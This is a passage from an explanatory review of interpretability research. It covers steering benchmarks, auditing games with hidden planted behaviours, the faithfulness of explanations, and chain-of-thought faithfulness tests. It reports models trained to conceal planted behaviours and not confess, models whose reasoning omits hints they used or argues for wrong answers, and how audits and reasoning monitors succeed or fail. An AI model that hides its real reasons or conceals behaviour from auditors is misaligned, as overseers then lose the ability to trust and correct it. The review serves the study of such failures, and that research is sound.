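*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that even a comparison with other places in the model can mislead. Earlier researchers had chosen 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the parts that pass information between words, because activity there distinguished true answers from false ones. Adjusting that activity made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that the same kind of adjustment to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, so the evidence for the chosen heads at first looked strong.

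They then used training to find the best possible edit for any given set of heads. Editing random heads this way often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training across all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, 5 worked about as well as training across all of them, and none of the 5 had stood out in the original search. The first comparison had been unfair to the random heads because the method of adjustment suited the chosen ones. This is one concept in one model, but it shows how a placebo can fail as a control.

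Location may matter more for removing an ability than for adding an influence. An added influence can outweigh the rest of the model from many places, but deleting a part should destroy an ability only if the ability depends on that part. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling the attention heads it identifies can remove specific capabilities.

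The best evidence comes from a case where the location of the information in the model is known. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers. They split the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the trainable weights. They then applied existing "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget. These methods worked well judging by the outputs, but they mostly failed to target the right weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method given the right location erased the details much more thoroughly.

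Boglioni and colleagues had to plant the details because they had no other reliable way to know the correct location. Checking one localisation method against another would show only whether the two agree. But ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to a known set of weights, so the experiment shows how useful a correct location would be without showing that anyone can find one.

A correct location can also go out of date during training. Developers sometimes find the circuit for a task, freeze the rest of the model and train only the circuit. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits while training two models with nothing frozen. The circuits moved, even for a task the model already did well, so freezing could lock parts that the updated circuit would have used. The attention parts moved much more than the layers that researchers associate with factual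 knowledge. Chen and colleagues think the approach has looked successful because developers have mostly used it to edit or remove facts.

### Steering compared with asking

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text. A developer might find a sparse autoencoder feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" and increase its activation. If the label is right, the model should start writing about the bridge, though the developer could also get this result by prompting the model.

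Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these options on two of Google's Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each of the layers they studied. A language model gave every response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, for how well it followed the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

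The combined score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A fluent response that is all about the bridge but only partly follows the instruction scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5, and one that ignores the instruction scores 0. The formula therefore penalises steering that works by damaging the rest of the response.

| Method | How it introduces the concept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | 0.894 |
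| LoReFT | Fine-tuning a small change to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction in the activations, learned from examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | The average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A labelled feature | 0.165 |

With every steering method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to choose the sparse autoencoder features. The features chosen this way were much better at detecting a concept in text (the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917), but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. So a feature that detects a concept well can still be poor at making the model produce it.

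Part of the problem is the labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels they used often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features by matching them to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering came close to LoRA's score on several topics, though prompting still scored higher. They kept only the 50 best matches from each site that passed their filters, so the result applies to concepts that have a good feature, and the concept a developer needs may not have one.

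Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage that makes a model less useful in production. They think it is more useful to researchers for checking labels. A low score on AxBench can mean that the label is wrong, that the feature doesn't control the concept, or that turning the feature up spoils the rest of the output, and the overall score doesn't distinguish between these.

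Orgad and colleagues, who argue for this sort of comparison, also want a method to keep working when the setting or random seed changes and to leave the model's other capabilities intact. These seem like reasonable defaults, but a method that loses to prompting may still be useful. Wu and colleagues point out that users can get around prompts and fine-tuning with jailbreaks, and the three scores don't measure how well a method resists jailbreaks.

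### Auditing games

An auditor looks for behaviour that the developers didn't intend and that the model may conceal. Nobody has a list of these behaviours for a real model, so researchers play auditing games, in which one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. In a 2025 game that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams succeeded. But people can't play again once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare many tools. AuditBench, which appeared in February 2026, uses an AI agent as the auditor so that researchers can repeat the game as often as they like.

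Its 56 models cover 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into a model using either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

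The best tool raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. It used a second model to write varied inputs and didn't read the internals of the model being tested. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, worked the same way. Tools that read or altered internals helped mainly when the model had learned the behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. In that case, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference with models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points after the stronger training against confession.

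The best tool, which has the model continue raw text, succeeded in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, but added much less on the other models. It may work so well on document-trained models because they learned their behaviour from raw text. The ranking of the tools therefore depends partly on how the researchers planted the behaviours, and nobody knows which method of planting them is most like the way a harmful behaviour would arise by accident.

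In one case, a sparse autoencoder's explanation led the agent to a useful action, but other tools worked better. The model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With the sparse autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and got the answer in 8 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which also read the model's internals, and in 15 with each of two tools that don't. A developer with time for only one tool would have no reason to choose the sparse autoencoder here.

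Tools can also have side effects on the auditor. Some agents could read reports from Petri, an automated system that puts models through difficult scenarios. These agents noticed a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that could only chat with the model. But they noticed a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60, because they relied on the reports and explored less. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, often made them report faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time on these. A false suspicion does little harm in the game, where the agent has ten guesses, but in a real audit developers would have to investigate every one.

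### A simulated auditor

In their audit for toxic training data, Guo and colleagues treat the 4-point gain from sparse autoencoder features as a behavioural value, which is supposed to measure the effect on human decisions, but no people took part. Qwen3-14B, the language model that acted as the auditor, had also written the feature descriptions, so it might interpret them more easily than a person would.

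The prompts also differed. Only the prompts with features gave Qwen the role of a security analyst, which could have changed its answers. The role probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because Qwen had the same role in the prompt with a single feature and its accuracy didn't improve. A bigger problem is that Qwen had to judge whether the model was "toxic/harmful", while the correct answer depended on the model's training data, and a model trained on toxic comments can easily write a harmless sentence.

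There was also only one model of each kind, so the features may have helped Qwen tell those two models apart without being a general sign of toxic training. Each judgement concerned a single text and the model's continuation of it. A real auditor could ask for a hundred more continuations, and Guo and colleagues didn't test whether these would have helped as much as the features did.

### Audits without an answer key

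In all of these games, researchers could mark the answers immediately because they had planted them. Success in the games may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. In the CHIVE experiments, which tested ordinary behaviour, the same kinds of tools gave no uplift.

If an auditor finds nothing wrong with a real model, the model may be safe or the auditor may have missed the problem. The difference might show only after release, in a situation nobody tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research.

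An audit that does find a problem isn't much easier to judge. Suppose an auditor reports that a model gives worse advice to some users, and the developers retrain it before release. If nobody complains afterwards, the audit may have prevented harm, or the behaviour may have been too rare to matter. The developers could find out by releasing the old model to a random half of their users, but if they believe the auditor, they have good reason not to risk harming those users.

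## What faithfulness to the model means

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this computation the model's reasoning process in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, but they also ask what a reasoning process is and how to compare two of them. Two very small programs make these questions easier to answer.

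### Two programs with the same outputs

Two programs each take a list of numbers and return the largest. The first sorts the list from smallest to largest and returns the last number. The second scans the list once, keeps a record of the largest number so far, and returns that number at the end. Given 3, 9, 4, both return 9.

Suppose someone explains each program with "It sorts the list and returns the last number". This predicts the output of both programs for every possible list, but it is faithful only to the first, because the second doesn't sort the list. Someone who believes this explanation of the second program would get a perfect score for counterfactual simulatability and still be wrong about how the program works. The mistake matters to anyone who wants to make the program faster, since sorting a long list usually takes more steps than scanning it.

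Agreement with a model's outputs is usually called fidelity. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines it as how accurately a simple model imitates the original. Input features are often correlated, so the imitation can get the same results from different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores of COMPAS, a system for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and drew conclusions about which features COMPAS uses. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin objects that the formula couldn't support those conclusions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that an imitation may depend on race, for example, when the original does not. Conversely, *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that even an imitation with perfect fidelity can leave out a problematic feature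 that the model uses.

Faithfulness is also different from accuracy about the world. "The answer is 9 because 3 and 4 are smaller" is true of the numbers but doesn't explain how the program found the answer. If a faulty scanning program skips the last number, it returns 4 for the list 3, 4, 9, and a faithful explanation of that answer has to include the fault.

A plausible explanation may not be faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations, which will probably produce convincing reasons for a model's decisions, but nothing in its training ensures that those reasons are the model's own. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge mistakes it for the model's real reasoning about a defendant.

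Some researchers think the field overemphasises faithfulness. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) criticises the view that an explanation is good to the extent that it reflects the model's internal causes, because users may find such explanations opaque or arbitrary. That is a good reason to test for understanding and effect as well, but the explanation "It sorts" is still false if the program scans.

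### Three assumptions behind existing tests

Without an agreed definition of faithfulness, researchers have tested for properties they expect faithful explanations to have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these tests. They don't say whether the assumptions are true, but counterexamples to each are easy to find.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter used this reasoning to examine heatmaps based on attention, the weights that control how much a language model draws on each word. They showed how to train a model that copies another's predictions but produces different heatmaps. The assumption is false for two programs that give the same outputs, one by sorting and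 the other by scanning. A method that correctly described this difference would count as unfaithful under the assumption.

According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Kindermans and colleagues therefore proposed shifting a model's inputs by a constant and checking whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same. But the assumption fails for a third program, which scans lists of up to ten numbers and sorts longer ones. Adding one small number to a list of ten barely changes the input and doesn't change the output, yet the program now sorts the list instead of scanning it, so a faithful explanation has to change too.

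The linearity assumption, which concerns heatmaps, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Researchers who rely on it delete the highest-scoring words and expect the decision to change. But if a model has to pick the largest number in the list 9, 3, 9, deleting either 9 doesn't change the answer, while deleting both changes it to 3. No set of independent scores can capture this, because the effect of deleting one 9 depends on whether the other is still there.

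These tests are imperfect, but Jacovi and Goldberg don't think human approval can replace them. People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing a heatmap with the words people would have highlighted has a similar problem. It favors explanations that show what the model should have used, which may not be what it did use when it made a mistake.

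They also warn against judging an explanation's faithfulness by how well people perform with it. They imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. On yes/no questions, a user who noticed the pattern could get every answer right by accepting the model's answer when content words were highlighted and reversing it when punctuation was. The heatmaps would be very useful, but false as accounts of what influenced the model.

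### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so they expect it to deviate from that reasoning on some inputs. Researchers can therefore keep finding counterexamples to methods without learning which methods are good enough to use.

They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for a model that classifies film reviews but not for one that answers questions. It might also be faithful for some inputs and not others, just as "It scans the list" is faithful to the third program only for lists of up to ten numbers. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, also distinguishes local from global faithfulness, although it defines both by how the model behaves, which is closer to fidelity.

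An explanation can leave something out without being wrong, so the argument that every explanation must deviate somewhere seems hasty. "It sorts the list and returns the last number" doesn't mention how the first program sorts, but it is true for every list. A single score for faithfulness can hide whether an explanation is incomplete or is false in some cases.

### How much detail to include

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows how one computation can have several accurate descriptions. Its example is bubble sort, which makes repeated passes through a list, comparing neighbouring numbers and swapping those in the wrong order, until no swaps are needed. The fullest description includes every comparison and swap. A shorter one gives only the list after each pass, and the shortest gives only the sorted result.

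"Reflects the computation" therefore means little without a specified level of detail. For a neural network, the lowest level is the arithmetic on its weights and activations, and the highest is the relation between inputs and outputs. Geiger and colleagues focus mainly on a level between these, which the neuroscientist David Marr called algorithmic. An explanation at this level describes the steps from input to output in terms people can follow.

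Too much detail can make an explanation misleading. Geiger and colleagues borrow a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. "It pecked because the target was crimson" is misleading because it suggests the bird would have ignored a scarlet target.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues use a theory called causal abstraction to define when a simpler account of a model is faithful. Researchers first specify which part of the model corresponds to each step in the account. The account is faithful if changing a step always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the model.

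We can tell the two programs apart by running each on 3, 9, 4 and pausing it just before it returns its answer. We then replace its stored list with the one it would have at that point on the input 8, 1, 5. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, because the new value comes from a run on another input. If the program sorts the list and returns the last number, it should now return 8. The first program does, because its stored list is now 1, 5, 8. The second returns 9, because it has already recorded the answer elsewhere and no longer uses the list.

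The same idea works on neural networks. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. It calculates a − b, b − a and a + b, replaces any negative result with zero, then adds the three values and halves the total.

| Input | a − b | b − a | a + b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 and 5 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 and 3, with the differences from 2 and 5 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |

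Geiger and colleagues simplify this to an account in which the network checks which number is larger and returns that one. Without an intervention, the account predicts every output correctly. But the intervention in the last row changes the result of the check to "the second number is larger", so the account predicts 3, while the network returns 6.5. Geiger and colleagues present the account as an abstraction of the network, but its prediction is wrong here because it leaves out the size of the difference, which the network also uses. A slightly more detailed account, "It adds the difference to the sum and halves the result", correctly predicts 6.5.

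Accounts of large models rarely match the models perfectly, so researchers can report the share of interventions on which the two agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this share as a degree of faithfulness. LIME's explanations can't be compared with a model in this way. Geiger and colleagues point out that LIME gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically, whatever happens inside them.

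A weak point in the definition is the correspondence between the account and the model. A researcher could argue that the scanning program's stored list, before the scan begins, represents the sorted list, because the sorted list can be worked out from it. If the researcher replaces the stored list with 8, 1, 5 at that moment, the program returns 8, just as "It sorts" predicts. The account will pass this test every time, but only because the researcher sorts the list when translating the program's state into the account's terms.

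Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm matches any network that solves the same task if the translation can be as complicated as the researcher likes. One task in their experiments was to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The researchers perfectly matched an algorithm for this task even to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

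Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, which can rotate the activations but can't do much computation of their own. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models store some information in non-linear ways, and Geiger and colleagues don't want to rule that out in advance. A claim that an account is faithful in this sense therefore depends on an assumption about how the model stores information.

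### The rationalisation objection

Many methods don't examine the model's internals. LIME, for instance, makes altered copies of an input, records the model's outputs for them, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. The formula then serves as the explanation. Critics consider such explanations rationalisations, meaning reasons that someone constructs after the decision. Their argument has three premises:

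1. The simple model computes something different from the original.
2. It also gives different outputs from the original in some cases.
3. An explanation with both faults can't give people much real understanding of the original model.

It follows that these methods don't provide much understanding, and the critics add that they mislead anyone who thinks they do.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since a short weighted formula is not a neural network. Rudin defends the second by writing that explanations "must be wrong", because if a simple model always agreed with the original, people could use the simple model instead. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, users can't tell whether it is right in the case they are looking at.

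Rudin prefers that people use models they can understand directly when the stakes are high. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the claim that a model is interpretable in this way also needs testing. Researchers had regarded attention, for example, as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on its faithfulness.

Sarkar (2024) makes a similar objection to the reasons language models give for their outputs. These reasons don't accurately reflect the process behind the output, so Sarkar suggests calling them "exoplanations" and using them to encourage critical thinking, not to understand the model.

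### Explanations as idealisations

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) examines a reply from the philosopher Fleisher, who rejects the third premise and compares methods like LIME to idealisations in science. An idealisation is a deliberate distortion that makes something easier to understand. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas particles as if they never interacted, but it still explains how pressure, volume and temperature are related. In Fleisher's view, LIME also simplifies the original model, picks out the features that made a difference, and focuses on one causal pattern among many.

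The gas law shows that the third premise is too strong, because people learn a lot from the law even though it computes something different from what the particles do and is sometimes inaccurate. But Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows only that these methods have the right aims, not that they succeed.

The gas law works because it distorts only things that make almost no difference. Physicists can add the interactions between molecules back into the calculation and see that they hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature. At high pressure they do matter, so physicists use another law. Other simplifications do harm. For example, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution counted nitrogen from roads only up to 5 km away but counted nitrogen from farms over much greater distances, so it overstated the farms' share of the pollution.

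An explanation of an AI model would have to meet the same standard. Matching the model's outputs isn't enough, because it doesn't show that the explanation found the right features. Sullivan suggests removing the features the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking that the model still makes the same decision. Sullivan knows of no experiment that does this, but Jacovi and Goldberg had already described tests in which researchers delete the lowest-scoring words. There is also evidence that explanation methods can fail, since Slack and colleagues hid the most important feature from both LIME and a related method, SHAP.

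Whether a distortion is acceptable also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Saying of the scanning program that "it sorts" is false, but this is harmless if the listener only wants to predict the program's answers, and not if they want to make it faster. The idealisation reply can therefore justify a feature attribution that leaves out minor influences, but not a false account of a model's internal steps given to someone who is asking what those steps are.

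Finally, Sullivan thinks users need to know that an explanation is an idealisation. Physicists who use the ideal gas model know that real gas particles interact, but a loan applicant who receives a short list of reasons from the lender has no comparable background and will probably assume that the list is complete.

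## Testing faithfulness by intervention

Most tests of faithfulness rest on the idea that if an explanation names a cause, changing that cause should change the output. For example, the lender's network refuses anyone with more than three recent credit inquiries, and the applicant has five. Doubling the income on the form doesn't change the refusal, so the explanation "Your income is too low" is false. Cutting the inquiries from five to two brings approval, as "Too many recent inquiries" predicts.

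But if a researcher cut them from five to four, the network would still refuse, and a true explanation would look false. The verdict depends on which alternative the researcher compares with what happened. This problem arises whether she changes the input, a language model's written reasoning, or the activity inside the model.

### Deleting the cited words

An explanation of a text model often consists of the words that supposedly decided the output. In 2020 DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for such explanations. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in its answer when it reads the whole text x, and let r be the cited words:

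comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Suppose a model is 0.90 confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence falls to 0.30 when the researcher removes the cited words, and it is 0.85 when only those words remain. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60, which suggests that the model needed these words. Sufficiency is 0.05, which suggests that they were nearly enough by themselves. (Confusingly, a low sufficiency score is the good result.)

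An explanation that cites the entire review gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0, and removing the cited words leaves no text. So the scores are only useful for comparing explanations of similar length. A word the model uses can also score badly if another word has the same effect, as the second 9 does in the list 9, 3, 9.

Deletion can also produce strange text. For example, "Not a dull moment" becomes "Not a moment". The model learned from ordinary writing, so it may lose confidence simply because the input is unlike anything it has seen. This could explain some of the drop from 0.90 to 0.30. If deleting the same number of random words lowers the confidence to 0.70, then perhaps 0.20 of the 0.60 drop has little to do with which words the explanation cited. The comparison is rough, since removing some words disrupts a sentence more than removing others.

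Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in 2019. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with a neutral value in both the training and test images, trained a new model, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Because the new model was trained on images with missing pixels, their strangeness can't explain the loss. But it is also a different model from the one that needed explaining. Suppose the lender retrains its network without the number of inquiries, and most applicants with many inquiries also have low incomes. The new network may learn to use income instead and do almost as well. A researcher who looked only at its accuracy would conclude that inquiries hadn't mattered much, even though the original network used nothing else.

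### Changing one idea at a time

Rewriting the input disrupts it less than deleting parts of it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to change one idea, or "concept", in a question while keeping the rest the same. They compared the concepts that influence a model's answers with the ones its explanations cite.

In one example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs, and its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, GPT-3.5 chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations still never cited gender.

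Their measure, causal concept faithfulness, turns this comparison into a number:

1. The causal effect of a concept is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes. Matton and colleagues measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart, and they average it over the alternative versions of the concept.
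2. The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence. It covers explanations for both the original and the edited questions.
3. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two quantities across the concepts in a question. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite what mattered most, and negative if they mostly cite what mattered least.

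One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with the measurements while the rich man checked the oven. The model had to say who was generally incompetent, or answer "undetermined".

| Concept | Effect on GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 cites it | Effect on GPT-4o | GPT-4o cites it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
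| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Which man was rich | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited a concept that hardly affected its answers and left out the one that mattered. GPT-3.5's explanations also left out a concept, one with almost as much influence as the concept they cited, despite a fairly high score of 0.72. That score is imprecise because it is a correlation over only three concepts, and its plausible values range from 0.17 to 1.00.

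The kind of edit also mattered, because a researcher who used only one kind would have missed one of two hidden influences. Both models almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question and gave its ambiguity as the reason. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, the question was at least as ambiguous, yet both models often chose the man who asked for help. So the mention of wealth had been part of the reason for not choosing, probably because of safety training. When the researchers instead swapped the two men's wealth, both models were more likely to call the man asking for help incompetent if he was the rich one.

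On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so these scores don't reliably rank the models. The individual cases are more informative. For one patient, Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, even though it affected Claude's answer more than any other concept.

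These tests rely on edits that change only one thing. Matton and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes in the edits, and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. If a model can guess someone's wealth from their job, deleting the mention of wealth may not change its answer.

### Damaging the reasoning text

A language model that writes out a chain of thought reads that text before it answers, so researchers can also intervene on the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

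One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When the 24% in its reasoning was changed to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still gave the right figure, but the model followed the altered reasoning.

How often the answer changed varied widely by subject. When Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the answer changed about 44% of the time for algebra problems and 2% for easy school science, averaged over the places where they cut it. When they inserted mistakes instead, the figures were 52% and 7%. The model got 96% of the easy science questions right without any reasoning, so the reasoning could add little. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning.

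These tests show whether the text affects the answer, which is only part of faithfulness. Someone who knows an answer at once may still accurately explain how they know it, and Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the conclusion could be faithful. And although the algebra answers clearly depended on the text, something the text never mentioned could also have influenced them.

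Lanham and colleagues also ran two tests for computation that the text might hide. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning doesn't come just from having more time to compute. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the choice of words probably didn't carry hidden information. The test with dots has the same weakness as deleting words, because the model may never have seen such input in training. Lanham and colleagues suggest this as a reason why accuracy fell slightly on some tasks.

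*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) applies the idea to every step. It compares the earlier steps that a sentence logically needs with the ones that change the model's probability of writing it. The model tended to be less certain of answers that depended heavily on steps outside their stated support, but this dependence poorly predicted whether an answer was right.

### Planting a hint

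Researchers can also alter the question instead of the reasoning, by adding something that could influence the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic published the best-known study of this kind in April 2025. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Others presented the answer as something the model had obtained through unauthorised access to the system.

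When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's did 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average much longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. Training Claude on harder problems made mentions more common at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

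Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer if a hint pointed to it. The models learned to choose the hinted answer in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument that the wrong answer was correct.

Later results vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran much the same test on 12 models with public weights and found mention rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements far more often in the models' reasoning (about 87.5%) than in the answers they then wrote for the user (about 28.6%).

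Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, using hints about the user's preferences. For example, a model might have to advise on a county's vote about resettling refugees, with a hint that the user is liberal or conservative. The hint appears either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returns, such as a set of emails. It is either a plain summary of the preference or raw material from which the model has to infer it.

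Gema and colleagues required the reasoning to record a decision to tailor the answer, not merely mention the preference. All 15 models met this standard more often when the preference was in the user's message than when the same words came from a tool, and more often when it was explicit. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap. A developer who tests only hints in the user's message could therefore overestimate how faithful a model's reasoning is when the model works through someone's inbox.

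The test is harder to apply to many of the newest closed models, because their developers release only a summary of the reasoning. The full reasoning might mention a hint that the summary leaves out.

### Hints that may not have mattered

If the model would have given the hinted answer anyway, the hint had no influence for the reasoning to mention. Comparing one run with the hint to one without it doesn't rule this out, since language models often change their answers between runs.

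Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions twice without a hint and changes its answer on 12 of them. If those changes spread evenly over the other three options, about 4 will land on the option that a hint would have named. When a researcher adds the hint, 20 answers switch to that option, and the model's explanation mentions the hint in 5 of those 20 cases, or 25%. But about 4 of the switches would probably have happened anyway, and leaving them out raises the rate to 5 out of 16, or 31%. This correction is too small if the hint names the right answer, because a model that gets a question wrong once may well get it right on the next attempt.

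Gema and colleagues use a control of this kind. They count an answer only if the model did not commit to a position on the same question when the user's preference was left out. That helps, but an undecided model might have agreed with the user by chance.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a cleaner solution in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It replaced multiple-choice questions with difficult maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, such as 4056, and kept only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model gets one of these right after seeing a clue, it almost certainly used the clue.

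METR also varied the difficulty of the clues. The clues it took from Anthropic were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. Others required more reasoning, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor acknowledged the clue.

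That result depends on the lenient "or" in the criterion. When METR required the text to acknowledge the clue, the models didn't do so reliably, even with difficult clues. Showing the steps may still be enough for some purposes. An AI monitor that saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue detected 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the runs in which it hadn't. METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on clues, and this may have made them more open about using them.

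Simple hints may influence a model's answer before its reasoning starts. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint as accurately as a language model that read the whole text afterwards. But a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so this is weaker evidence than an intervention.

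Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested the opposite possibility, that a hint can act through reasoning that never mentions it. They took reasoning that a model had written with the hint in view but without naming it, and mixed it with the original question. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

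effect through the text = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

In Zaman and Srivastava's main experiment, the hint from a Stanford professor had an effect through the reasoning text that was clearly different from zero for all three models and all three sets of questions. They conclude that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

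They are right that such text can affect the answer. But suppose a model settles on C because of the professor and then writes a persuasive argument for C. The argument makes any reader, including the model itself, more likely to answer C, so the effect through the text is large. A reader would still have the wrong idea of why the model chose C, because the argument leaves out the one thing that changed the answer. That omission is serious for someone who wants to know the reason.

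Zaman and Srivastava also generated many texts for each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the professor hint was close to 90%, and they take this as further evidence of incompleteness. But if each text independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time, and a user normally sees only one text.

### Changing activity inside the model

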